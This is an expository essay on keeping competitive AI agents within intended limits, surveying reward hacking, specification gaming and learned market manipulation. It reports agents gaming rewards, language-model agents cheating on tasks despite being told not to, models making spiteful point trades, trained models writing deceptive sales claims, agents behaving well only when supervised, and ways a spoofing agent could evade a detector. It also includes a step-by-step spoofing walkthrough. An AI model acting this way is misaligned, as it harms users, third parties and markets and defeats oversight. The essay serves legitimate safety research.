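# Bounding winning objectives in learned agents and detecting rare violations

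## What is a winning objective, and what would it mean to bound it?

A winning objective is a goal measured by success in competition, such as profit in a market, victory in a game or first place in a ranking. Engineers give such goals to software agents that trade shares, set prices and play games, and many of these agents learn to win by practice, without a programmer writing out a strategy. The people who set the goal nearly always mean something narrower than its wording. For example, a firm that wants profit from a trading agent wants it from honest trading. Bounding a winning objective means making the agent keep to such limits while still competing well. This requires expressing the limit in a form that the agent's training or controls can use, and checking whether the agent keeps to it, which is hard when violations are rare.

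### An agent that trades one stock

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes about the simplest version of an agent that buys and sells a single company's shares. Each trading day the agent receives a description of its situation, called the *state*: its cash, the share price, the number of shares it holds and some statistics on recent price movements. It picks one of three *actions*: sell one share, do nothing, or buy one share. The price then moves, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number equal to the change in the total value of its cash and shares.

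*FinRL Contests* (Wang, Holzer and colleagues, 2025), a report on a series of competitions for trading agents, gives an example of an agent that may trade several shares at once. It starts with $100,000 in cash and 10 shares at $200, or $102,000 in all. It buys 5 more shares, which leaves $99,000 and 15 shares. The price then rises to $201, and the account holds 99,000 + 15 × 201 = $102,015, so the reward, which is the change in the account's value, is 15. Each step's closing value is the next step's opening value, so over a year the intermediate values cancel and the rewards add up to the account's final value minus its starting value. An agent that maximises its total reward therefore maximises only profit.

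The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The policy can be a lookup table or a large neural network, and it may give probabilities instead of a single choice. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent learns its policy instead of having a person write it. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on the subject, describes a learner that discovers by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, even though the reward often comes long after the action. For example, a share that the agent buys today may earn nothing for a month.

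One common method of handling the delay, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state s and action a. This is an estimate of the immediate reward plus the value of the rewards expected afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. At first the estimates are worthless and the agent acts more or less at random. Each reward corrects an estimate, and the agent comes to favour the actions with higher estimates, though it must still try the others occasionally because one of them may be better. In this way the agent can find a strategy that its designers never thought of and might not have wanted.

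The reward is 15 regardless of why the price rose. Other traders may have bid it up after good news, or because the agent had posted large buy orders that it was always going to cancel, a form of manipulation known as spoofing. An agent can discover spoofing if it practises against traders who react to its orders, but not if it practises on recorded prices, as Wang and Zhang's agents did, because those prices do not respond to what it does. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) used a simulated market with traders who react. The agent's reward was the dollar gain or loss on each position it closed, minus a small fee for every message to the exchange.

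The standard advice on rewards deliberately leaves the means open. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, another chapter of the textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) recommend that a chess-playing agent receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, because an agent rewarded for taking pieces might learn to do that and lose the game. The reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". This is sound advice for teaching skill, but a bound restricts how the agent achieves its goal. If designers follow the advice exactly, only the rules of the environment limit the agent's methods.

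### Proxies, and the boat that did not finish

Profit is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The trading agent's owner wants it to earn money legally by judging the company better than other traders do. The owner can't measure that directly but can easily read the account balance. Rudner and Toner (2021) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that designers of machine learning systems must write down an objective as mathematics, and so end up with a simplified version of what they meant. The simplified version is often good enough, but a good one is harder to find for more complex tasks.

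The textbook example of a proxy going wrong comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say that the goal is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing well. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

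In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave the usual definition of this kind of behaviour, which satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They add that the boat failed only if the aim was to finish the race. As a test of the learning algorithm it succeeded, since the algorithm found a better way to increase its reward. They place the fault in the design of the reward, where rewards for hitting targets along the way changed which policy was best. Rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces is the same mistake.

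### The bound people mean and the bound they write

Byrd suggests imagining an unspoken "without doing anything bad" at the end of every objective. The *intended bound* is that unspoken limit, which people want the agent to respect whether or not anyone has written it down. The *written bound* is the limit as it appears in a reward, constraint, rule or instruction.

Rudner and Toner draw a closely related distinction, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, which is for the mug to arrive in reasonable time without it or anything else breaking. The design specification is what the designer puts into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. An intended bound is part of the ideal specification and a written bound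 is part of the design specification, but we can observe only what the system does.

The intended bound for the trading agent might be that it must not mislead other traders about supply and demand. Suppose its owner writes this as a limit of fifty cancelled orders a day. An agent could mislead the market with forty-nine cancellations, and an honest one might need sixty on a day when prices move fast. Out-of-bounds behaviour means a breach of the intended bound, so it includes the forty-nine misleading cancellations but not the sixty honest ones, even though the written rule allows the former and forbids the latter. The owner may not be able to write a much better rule. Byrd describes spoofing as behaviour that people can illustrate with examples but cannot yet define in terms a program could check.

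### Three ways for a bound to fail

The simplest failure is that nobody wrote a bound, as with the boat or a trading agent rewarded only for profit. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, give the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. An objective that mentions only the box gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking the vase. A broken vase is a *side effect*, a change the agent causes that its objective does not count. Leike and colleagues also built a small grid-based version in which an agent earns reward for reaching a goal and has to push a box out of the way. The shorter route leaves the box where the agent cannot move it back, while a longer route keeps the move reversible. A second score, which the agent never sees, deducts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner. The two learning algorithms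 they tried on problems of this type learned to earn the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score.

A written bound can also differ from the intended one. The fifty-cancellation rule is an invented example. Leike and colleagues built a purer one, in which an agent loses points for taking a shortcut across a certain tile, but only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. The designers want the agent to behave the same whether or not the supervisor is there. But an agent that takes the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away, and only then, earns the most reward and is never penalized. Leike and colleagues compare this to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

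In the remaining kind of failure, unlike these, the written bound is right but the agent still breaks it on rare occasions. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet. The reward matched what the designers wanted, which was for the humanoid not to fall. After 300,000 practice runs, it still fell about once in every 110,000 runs, because it had met too few of the difficult starting positions to learn to handle them.

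Leike and colleagues separate *specification problems*, where the visible reward differs from the hidden measure of what people want, from *robustness problems*, where the two are the same and the agent falls short of both. Missing and mistaken bounds are specification problems, and rare breaches of a correct bound are robustness problems. If the bound is missing or mistaken, a test that scores the agent by its own reward will not reveal the problem, and further training on that reward may entrench the behaviour. People have to add or correct the bound. If the bound is already correct, the remaining work is to find and stop breaches. In practice, a team that sees one suspicious trade in a million may not know at first whether its rule failed to cover the case or the agent broke the rule.

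### Why good averages hide rare breaches

Suppose the trading agent earns $100 on an ordinary day, but on one day in 10,000 it does something that brings its owner a $500,000 fine. In the long run the fines average $50 a day, which halves the profit to $50. If the owner tests the agent for 1,000 days, about four years of trading, the chance of seeing no bad day is 0.9999^1000, or roughly 90 percent. In about nine tests out of ten, then, the agent would average a profit of $100 a day. In the tenth it would typically average a loss of $400 a day, so no test of this length would give an average close to the true $50.

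An average can be estimated quickly only when no single outcome can be very large. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. If one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving, the manufacturer has to drive at least 100 million miles before the average is informative. In their experiments, even a test as long as training could miss every failure and leave "a false sense of safety". Rare failures are also a problem for training, because a penalty that the agent almost never incurs hardly changes its policy.

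A breach that makes money and goes undetected is worse, because the accounts record it only as profit. Wang and Zhang judged their agents on return, return relative to volatility, largest fall in value and how closely they followed the market. The best agent earned 55.5 percent a year in a test covering 2019 and 2020. These four measures are ordinary for a trading strategy, but none would reveal a breach of market rules. The omission did no harm in a test on recorded prices, where manipulation could not have worked, but it would matter a good deal for an agent in a live market.

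### When the goal comes in words

Training builds the objective of Byrd's stock-trading agent into its policy through rewards, and the policy then runs without them. A language model can be given its goal when it is used. If someone types an instruction to run a shop at the highest possible profit, the model works out what to do from the text, with no change to its parameters. The written bound is then a sentence instead of a term in a formula. The advantage is that a language model has been trained on text about fraud, and could in principle fill in a limit that its user forgot to mention. Byrd's agent can't do this because it perceives only a handful of true-or-false facts, such as whether it holds shares or has orders open, and no combination of them can express the idea of misleading somebody.

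*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) argues that language-model agents still have a proxy and a true objective, with the prompt as the proxy and the user's unstated intent as the true objective. The paper seems right that there is a gap between the two, but less right about how models come to exploit it, since a prompt does not push a model towards a loophole over thousands of trials. That pressure comes from the model's earlier training, in which developers used proxies of their own. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists human annotations, labels from other AI systems and automatic checks. A language-model agent can therefore have one gap from its training and another from its instructions.

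Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, examined both routes in a text version of the boat race, played on a grid. Without any training on the task, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. This only partly resembles the 2016 case. Circling in the lagoon scored higher than racing, whereas GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 points of visible reward against Qwen's 24.1, so its loop was a poor strategy even by the visible reward. The researchers also hadn't told either model the purpose of the game. The training results are closer to the original problem. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward across several of these grid tasks, that reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

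Stating a limit explicitly helps a language model keep to it, but only partly. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current agents assignments whose context made clear that the user expected honest work, and most of the assignments included a planted way to cheat. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11 to 78 percent, though ordinary work may offer fewer chances to cheat. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably stop it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with the own-work reminder than without it.

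## Why does optimising to win cause harm nobody asked for?

OpenAI's boat rammed other boats although nobody had rewarded ramming, and the users in CheatBench wanted honest work. Harm like this can arise without bad intent because the objective leaves out something people care about, because the agent's score improves when a rival does badly, or because the agent can profit from other people's mistakes. Competition can then make the harm more common by moving money and users towards whichever agent wins.

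### What the objective leaves out

Suppose a firm has 10 units of effort to divide between profit, p, and fairness to its customers, f. The true value is √p + √f, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The best split is 5 and 5, which is worth √5 + √5 = 4.47. If the firm lets an agent choose the split and rewards it only for p, the agent puts all 10 units into profit and the value falls to √10 = 3.16. The agent cuts fairness to zero only because effort spent on fairness could raise p instead.

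Most of the loss comes from moving the last unit, which adds 0.84 to the 0.47 already lost in going from 5/5 to 9/1. If the firm had started at 1/9, the same reward would have improved the outcome until the split reached 5/5, and anyone watching that early stage would have had good reason to approve of the reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about rewards that omit things people value. In their model, the world has L attributes, each with a minimum value, and people want more of every one. Resources are limited and every attribute uses some, so eventually more of one means less of another. The agent's reward depends on only J of the attributes (J < L). If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could lower a missing attribute slightly,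 use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its reward, and get more reward, so the state would not be final.

Their second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if some missing attribute can fall low enough and if moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for any given value, the feasible states worth at least that much must form a compact set.) They illustrate this with a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the community's well-being. Rewarding only the first two, or any other pair, improves the service for a while and then makes it worse than it was at the start.

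Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the second theorem is weaker than it looks, because real floors may be too high for disaster. In the square-root example, value can never go below zero. If the firm had been lazy and put only 2 units into each aim, for a value of 2.83, the agent rewarded for profit alone would raise the value to 3.16. Neth also finds the compactness condition too strict, because it excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit, and proxies can fail there too. Neth proposes a different condition, which requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they began. In the example, the condition holds for any firm that starts with some fairness and a value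 above 3.16. None of these results gives a speed, so the harm could take a long time to appear.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the agent holds every missing attribute constant. Neth replies that people usually leave an attribute out because they can't measure it, which makes it hard to hold constant.

For winning objectives, I think the assumption to check is that every attribute uses up resources. In the example, this means that fairness must reduce profit. But if fair treatment brings customers back, an agent rewarded for profit has a reason to treat them fairly.

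### Scoring against a rival

Suppose an agent can pay 1 to make its rival lose 3. An agent rewarded for its own profit has no reason to do this, but one rewarded for its profit minus the rival's gains −1 + 3 = 2, while the two together lose 4. Adding a forgotten attribute to the objective would not help here, because the objective already includes the rival's profit, with a minus sign.

An agent has less incentive to attack a rival when it has more rivals, so a contest with two front-runners is more dangerous than a crowded one. If the agent's score is its profit minus the average of its rivals' profits, the same attack gains 0.5 against two rivals, breaks even against three and loses against four or more.

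*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) surveys economists' research on the same incentive among people. In the basic model, a contestant's payoff is the loser's prize, plus the chance of winning times the gap between the prizes, minus the cost of effort and sabotage. The contestants' chances add up to 1, so a contestant can raise their own chance by weakening a rival as well as by improving. A contestant increases sabotage until one more unit would cost as much as the extra chance of winning is worth. A wider prize gap should therefore increase both effort and sabotage, and *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory experiment, found that it did. Participants used the destructive option less when it was called "sabotage". Spanish football teams fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls, after a win became worth three league points instead of two. An organiser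 who narrows the gap to discourage sabotage will usually get less effort as well.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* applies the argument to contests between programs, where ranking rewards a program when another fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that developers avoid selecting agents based on their performance relative to others.

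Some evidence suggests that language models make such trades without being trained to. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose among options that gave points to themselves and to another model. In one version, the first option gave 5 points to the chooser and 7 to the other, and the second gave 4 and 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the second every time, giving up 1 point to leave the other model with 5 fewer. Mistral-Small-3.2 reliably did the same. The researchers still rate it as the most cooperative of the eight because it justified the choice by fairness. Llama-4-Maverick went further and accepted losses to impose penalties on its rival. The points had no use and the prompt described an evaluation, so the models may simply have treated the task as a contest.

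### Profiting from other people's mistakes

When customers or voters decide who wins, an agent can succeed by being better or by seeming better. If people misjudge in a predictable way, the agent can learn to exploit the mistake during training without anyone pointing it out. Spoofing, for example, works because other traders mistake false orders for real demand.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each picked the message they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. No step directly rewarded falsehood. Yet harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone,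 although the product description did not mention silicone. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for Qwen3-8B under one training method. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, even though its posts became more popular.

The gains held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56 percent of 925 comparisons, but it is less clear that deception produced those gains. Under the other training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches with misleading claims rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, while its win rate improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Some of the misleading claims may therefore have been a by-product of training that did not help Qwen win.

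### How competition selects for harm

Harmful methods can spread even if no agent learns anything. For example, honest funds might start with 90 percent of investors' money and grow by 5 percent a year, while a manipulative fund starts with the other 10 percent and grows by 15 percent. After 25 years the manipulative fund would hold just over half the money, although no fund had changed its behaviour. It would reach that share sooner if investors moved their money to the fund with better returns.

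AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives the example of a firm that would like to use a safer but more expensive pesticide. If it does, it loses business to a competitor that uses the cheap one, and the fields get the cheap pesticide anyway. Better tools for finding profitable methods could increase the pressure to use pesticides whose harm is harder to trace. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also counts selection pressure among the main risks from interacting AI systems, though by its own account it almost entirely neglects the benefits of such systems. AI Impacts gives the counterargument that advanced AI could also ease destructive competition, and that this effect may be just as large.

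### Rivals, third parties and the contest itself

A bound on a winning objective can't forbid all harm, because somebody has to lose. A baker who sells better bread takes customers from the baker next door, which is how competition is supposed to work. Harm to a rival is out of bounds only when it comes from methods the contest excludes. Chowdhury and Gürtler recount that in the 1890s the National Cash Register Company sent salesmen to follow its rivals' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders.

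Unlike the competitors, third parties never entered the contest and cannot win it. They include the buyer of the supposed silicone case and people who live beside the sprayed field. If one firm sabotages another's research, the public may lose an invention.

The contest itself suffers when it no longer serves its purpose, such as finding the best player or a sensible price. With three or more contestants, the most able often attract the most sabotage. Some of them may then stay away, and others hold back in the early rounds to avoid becoming targets. Spoofing can harm competitors, bystanders and the contest itself at once. It takes money from the traders it misleads, distorts the price an ordinary saver pays, and makes prices a worse guide to what a company is worth.

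### The MACHIAVELLI games

In 2023, Pan, Chan and colleagues built the MACHIAVELLI benchmark to test whether pursuing a score leads to harm. It consists of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player chooses among written actions. Labels on the actions record the points earned, along with any deception, killing, stealing or other violations, gains in power, and harm to other characters' well-being. Most of the labelled harm falls on third parties in the story, so the benchmark tests the effects of leaving values out of the objective more than the effects of rivalry.

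In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) reran the main comparison on ten of the games. They trained a reinforcement-learning agent to maximise each game's points and measured violations on a scale where an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points, out of 100 | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained on points alone | 29.67 | 162 |
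| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.65 | 106 |
| Trained on points, then steered at an equal weight | 15.6 | 100 |

The artificial conscience from the 2023 work is a classifier that scores each action for harm. During training, if the harm score passes a threshold, the agent's estimate of the action's value drops by a fixed penalty. This removed about nine-tenths of the violations beyond those a random agent commits, and lowered the agent's score by only 2 points. Most of the extra harm was therefore unnecessary for a high score. The agent trained on points alone caused it because nothing in its reward favoured the harmless route.

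Mujtaba and colleagues' steering method leaves the trained agent unchanged and mixes its preferences with a classifier's when it acts. It reduced violations slightly further but lost almost half the points. One likely reason is that an agent penalised during training can learn other ways to score, whereas steering after training only discourages the ones it has already learned. Violations are totalled over a whole game, so an agent that survives longer has more chances to commit them, but the two agents' scores were too close for this to explain much of the gap between 162 and 106.

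### When competition helps outsiders

Competition usually benefits people outside it. Firms that compete for customers tend to cut prices and improve their products, so customers gain at the losing firm's expense. Even attacks on rivals can help. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that exposing a political opponent's lies counts as sabotage in the economic sense and gives voters better information. They add that if contestants are only lobbying or bribing for a prize, sabotage that discourages them can reduce waste.

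These benefits depend on outsiders choosing the winner, being able to judge what they are getting, and bearing most of any harm their choice causes. A restaurant's regular customers can taste the food, but they can't easily tell how the kitchen disposes of its waste, and the people downstream have no say in which restaurant succeeds. An agent rewarded for the restaurant's profit would have good reason to improve the food but little reason to keep its waste out of the river.

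Honest play also wins more often when the same parties keep meeting, because a cheated customer can leave and a cheated rival can retaliate. Ruthlessness can limit itself even when contestants don't remember past encounters. In the hawk–dove game from biology, hawks fight over a prize and doves share it or retreat. If the prize is worth 4 and losing a fight subtracts 10 from a hawk's payoff, hawks do well while they are rare, but once they exceed 40 percent of the population, they meet each other so often that doves do better. This limit protects the contestants more than anyone else, because it works only when aggressors harm one another. A fund that misleads the public isn't harmed in the same way when other funds do it too.

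Penalties can make honesty more profitable than manipulation where reputation does not. A manipulation that earns $1,000 and brings a $50,000 penalty if detected is profitable on average whenever the chance of detection is below 2 percent.

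## Do trading agents learn to manipulate markets?

Trading agents do learn to manipulate simulated markets if other traders react predictably to their orders. Byrd's agent, which was rewarded only for making money, learned spoofing by trial and error. It is harder to tell whether Byrd's later corrections stopped the agent from manipulating the market or only made its behavior look less like the spoofing in the training examples.

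### The order book, and how spoofing earns money

A stock exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of the offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks) that nobody has yet accepted. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which takes the best price available, while one who can wait sends a limit order, which specifies a price and stays in the book until somebody accepts it or the trader cancels it. Cancelling is normal, since an offer may no longer be a good one after prices move. Many traders watch the book because a surplus of bids over asks suggests that the price is about to rise.

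Suppose the book for a share shows bids for 1,000 shares at around $10.00 and asks for 1,500 at around $10.02. A spoofer could proceed as follows:

1. It buys 500 shares at $10.02, which leaves asks for 1,000.
2. It places bids for 5,000 shares at $9.99, just below the best bid, where they are unlikely to trade. The book now shows six times as many shares wanted as offered.
3. Other traders take this for real demand and raise their own bids, until the best bid is $10.08. The spoofer moves its false bids up behind them.
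4. It sells its 500 shares at $10.08 and cancels the false bids.

The spoofer has made 6 cents a share, or $30, and the traders who bought at the higher price lose when it falls back. The scheme is risky because a large seller might accept the false bids before the spoofer can cancel them, leaving the spoofer with 5,000 unwanted shares. It also needs traders who use the order book to predict prices, because false orders can't mislead those who ignore it. Wang and Wellman's model in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* includes both types of trader.

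### Byrd's market and its recogniser

Byrd put 1,010 background traders into an open-source market simulator. Five hundred "zero-intelligence" traders bid and offer at random around a private estimate of the share's worth. Another 500 value traders buy when the market price is below their private estimate and sell when it is above. The remaining ten represent high-frequency trading firms and predict short-term price moves from the order book.

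Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand, following roughly the steps above, and varied the size and placement of its false bids over hundreds of simulated days. The program made money, the order-book traders lost money, and the value and zero-intelligence traders did slightly better than usual. Byrd's explanation is that the order-book traders normally profit at the expense of the other two groups, and could no longer do so.

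These runs supplied the examples for a *recogniser*, a trained classifier that scores how closely a sequence of actions resembles a forbidden behaviour. Spoofing depends on the sequence of actions, since no single order is spoofing by itself. Buying shares, placing three low bids, selling the shares and then cancelling the bids looks like spoofing, but the same eight actions may not if the sale comes before the purchase. Byrd therefore cut each trader's record into stretches of 20 actions, about 2.6 million in all, of which 3.2 percent came from the spoofing program. A neural network learned to give each stretch a score, Θ, between 0 and 1. On roughly 520,000 stretches held back from training, the version Byrd adopted raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

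The recogniser's accuracy is suspiciously high. It used only two facts about each action: whether it placed or cancelled an order, and whether the order was to buy or to sell. Adding price and size did not improve it. In a test of a similar network, the pattern of placing and cancelling alone was enough to catch all but 18 of about 17,000 spoofing stretches. A stretch counted as spoofing if the spoofing program had produced it, so the network may have learned to tell that program's habits from those of three simple types of trader, more than anything general about misleading people. Its accuracy would also mean less in a market where spoofing was much rarer than 3 percent.

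### The agent that could not cancel, and the one that could

Byrd then replaced the hand-written program with a Q-learning agent. Its full set of actions had six options: buy at the going price, place a bid slightly below the market, refresh that bid, cancel all open orders, sell everything, or do nothing. Byrd trained each version of the agent for ten simulated days, measured it over the next ten, and repeated this process ten times.

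A restricted agent could only buy, sell or do nothing. It could not spoof because it could not place low bids or cancel orders, and its recogniser score was practically zero. It still earned an average of $405 a day and lost money on only 5 percent of days.

The unconstrained agent had the full menu and the same reward. It earned an average of $23,644 a day with low bids for 750 shares, $120,997 with 1,500 and $61,764 with 2,500. Its recogniser score averaged 0.755 across all sizes, not far below the 0.842 of Byrd's hand-written spoofing policy, which used the same menu. The agent also had rare but catastrophic losses, probably when somebody accepted its false bids.

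Byrd's agent only had to discover how to order the actions that make up a spoof. Its menu already contained those actions, and it could see whether the market had moved since it placed a bid, which a spoofer needs to know. But nothing in the reward indicated that order, and honest trading with the same menu was also profitable. A designer who wanted a capable trader, with no thought of spoofing, could easily choose the same menu.

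### Two corrections

Both corrections leave the menu alone and use the recogniser's score to make spoofing less attractive. *Reward scaling* changes what the agent learns from. When it closes a position at a profit r, it receives

r′ = r × (1 − Θ),

where Θ is the score of its last 20 actions. A $1,000 profit that follows a stretch scored 0.9 counts as $100.

*Action reranking* changes how the agent chooses. Byrd's agent normally picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is its estimate of the action's long-run value. Under reranking, the recogniser scores the agent's recent history with each candidate action added to it, and the probability becomes proportional to

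exp(Q × (1 − Θ)).

Suppose an agent chooses between a spoofing action with an estimate of 3 and an honest one with an estimate of 1. Uncorrected, it picks the spoofing action 88 percent of the time. If the recogniser scores the spoofing action as certain (Θ = 1) and the honest one at Θ = 0, their weights become exp(0) = 1 and exp(1) = 2.72, and the spoofing action's share falls to 27 percent. So reranking can make a flagged action less likely, but it never rules the action out. If an action's estimate is negative, flagging it makes it more likely, because the formula pulls every flagged estimate towards zero.

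Reward scaling removes only a fraction of the profit, so it is a weak penalty when cheating earns a hundred times as much as honest trading. Byrd's hand-written spoofing policy earned $48,627 a day, and a matching honest policy earned $517. Multiplying the spoofing profit by 1 − 0.842 leaves about $7,700, still fifteen times the honest profit. The formula uses the score at the moment of sale, which would have to be about 0.99 to make honesty more profitable. It may have been that high, since 0.842 is an average over the whole day.

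The results below are average dollars per simulated day. The unconstrained agent's profit is for 2,500-share bids only.

| Agent | Recogniser score | Agent's profit | Fastest order-book trader | Each of the other nine | Each value trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | 405 | 2,123 | −1,776 | −32 |
| Hand-written spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −14,827 | −158,853 | 531 |
| Unconstrained | 0.755 | 61,764 | −214,718 | −756,587 | 3,413 |
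| Action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −12,070 | −83,964 | 227 |
| Reward scaling | 0.072 | 19,987 | −10,882 | −86,130 | 263 |

### Did the corrected agents stop manipulating?

Byrd concludes that the corrected agents earned respectable profits without learning to spoof, which holds if spoofing is measured by the recogniser's score. They also caused far less damage than the unconstrained agent and avoided its catastrophic losses.

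The other columns are less reassuring. Nine of the order-book traders each lost around $85,000 a day when the market contained a corrected agent, compared with less than $2,000 when it contained the restricted one. The value traders lost a little when the agent could not spoof and gained when it did, and they also gained with the corrected agents. The fastest order-book trader lost money with the corrected agents, as it did in the table's two spoofing rows. This is a weaker sign, because that trader still made money when the unconstrained agent's bids were for 1,000 shares or fewer. With the corrected agents, the order-book traders lost about half to four-fifths as much as the hand-written spoofing policy cost them. Most of this money went to other traders. Under reranking, the order-book traders lost about $768,000 a day in total, of which the agent kept $22,000 and the thousand slower traders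 gained nearly all the rest.

The difference between the corrected agents and the restricted agent has a possible innocent explanation. Only the corrected agents could place low bids, so the restriction ruled out honest low bids as well as manipulative ones. A large bid influences traders who read the order book even if the bidder wants to buy. An honest agent with the full set of actions might therefore do more harm, and earn more, than one that can only buy at the going price. Byrd's honest policy does not settle this, because it never places low bids either. The missing comparison is with an agent that can place low bids but must leave them in the book for, say, a minute.

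More likely, a good part of the profit still came from misleading the order-book traders. Saving a few cents by buying patiently would hardly raise earnings fortyfold, and something evidently kept leading those traders into losing trades. An agent could mislead them and still get a low score in at least two ways. It could mix its false bids with other orders so that a stretch of 20 actions no longer resembles the training examples. Or it could spoof rarely, since an agent that spoofed outright in one stretch out of 23 and behaved perfectly in the others would average 0.043. Byrd's review of earlier work mentions a 2020 study by Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman in which a spoofing agent, trained against a detector, learned to pass as a market maker, a trader who legitimately posts both bids and asks.

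One could answer the question from the order logs by counting how often the corrected agents cancelled bids just after selling, and by checking whether a second recogniser, trained on different spoofing programs, agreed with the first. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance "can only inhibit behavior that it recognizes" and recommends using several detectors together.

### Manipulation without false orders

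A trader can also move a price with real trades. Early work on learned manipulation supplied the manipulative methods in advance. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled spoofing and pinging, a similar but legal practice, to find what encourages a trader to use them. Because the model already included these actions, it could learn when to use them but could not discover how to manipulate a market on its own.

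In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) let their agent choose only how much to buy or sell at each of 21 steps, and it had to start and finish with no shares. In their market, a large order moves the price only slightly more than a small one, so a trader can profit from its own effect on the price. In a simplified version, every order moves the price by 10 cents regardless of size, and trades at the new price. A trader who starts at $10.00 and buys 100 shares in ten equal orders pays between $10.10 and $11.00 per share, or $10.55 on average. Selling all 100 in a single order lowers the price only to $10.90, so the trader gains $35. If an order's effect grew in proportion to its size, the sale would push the price back to $10.00 and the trader would lose $55.

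Tsaknaki and colleagues compared their learning agent with a conventional method that was given the correct equations for the market and estimated only their parameters from the same amount of data. The result depended on how much the price moved at random. When random movement was small, the conventional method did better. When it was moderate, the agent found profitable manipulation and beat the conventional method, even with limited training data. When it was large, neither method could find a profitable manipulation. A noisy market therefore gave some protection, because the agent could not distinguish its own effect on the price from chance.

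The agent started and ended with no shares, and the price had no trend of its own, so the agent could not profit by picking good shares. It could profit only through manipulation, whereas Byrd's agent could also profit by trading honestly. The experiment is therefore good evidence about whether an agent can find a manipulation, but much weaker evidence about whether it would prefer manipulation to honest trading.

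### Speculators who exploit trend-followers

Some investors buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026, joint work with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji) studies a market in which a few well-informed speculators trade alongside these trend-followers. The speculators could profit together by buying heavily after good news, letting the trend-followers push the price above the asset's value, and selling to them near the peak. They could do the reverse after bad news.

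Independent speculators face two obstacles to creating and exploiting bubbles together. Once a large bubble has formed, each wants to sell before the others. If one fails to do its part early on, no bubble forms, so the others have little to withhold as punishment. The simulated speculators overcame both obstacles without communicating. They learned rules under which certain price movements trigger a change in how they all trade. Where trend-following was strong, they settled on creating and exploiting bubbles.

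*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) compares "reactive" Q-learning, which only adjusts to past results, with a version whose added structure helps it anticipate how its trades will affect later prices. When the asset's true value rose, the planning agents pushed the price above it and then unwound their positions as the price fell back. The reactive agents, which could not plan, did not do this. A firm that tests an older, simpler learning method in place of the agent it means to use may therefore be falsely reassured.

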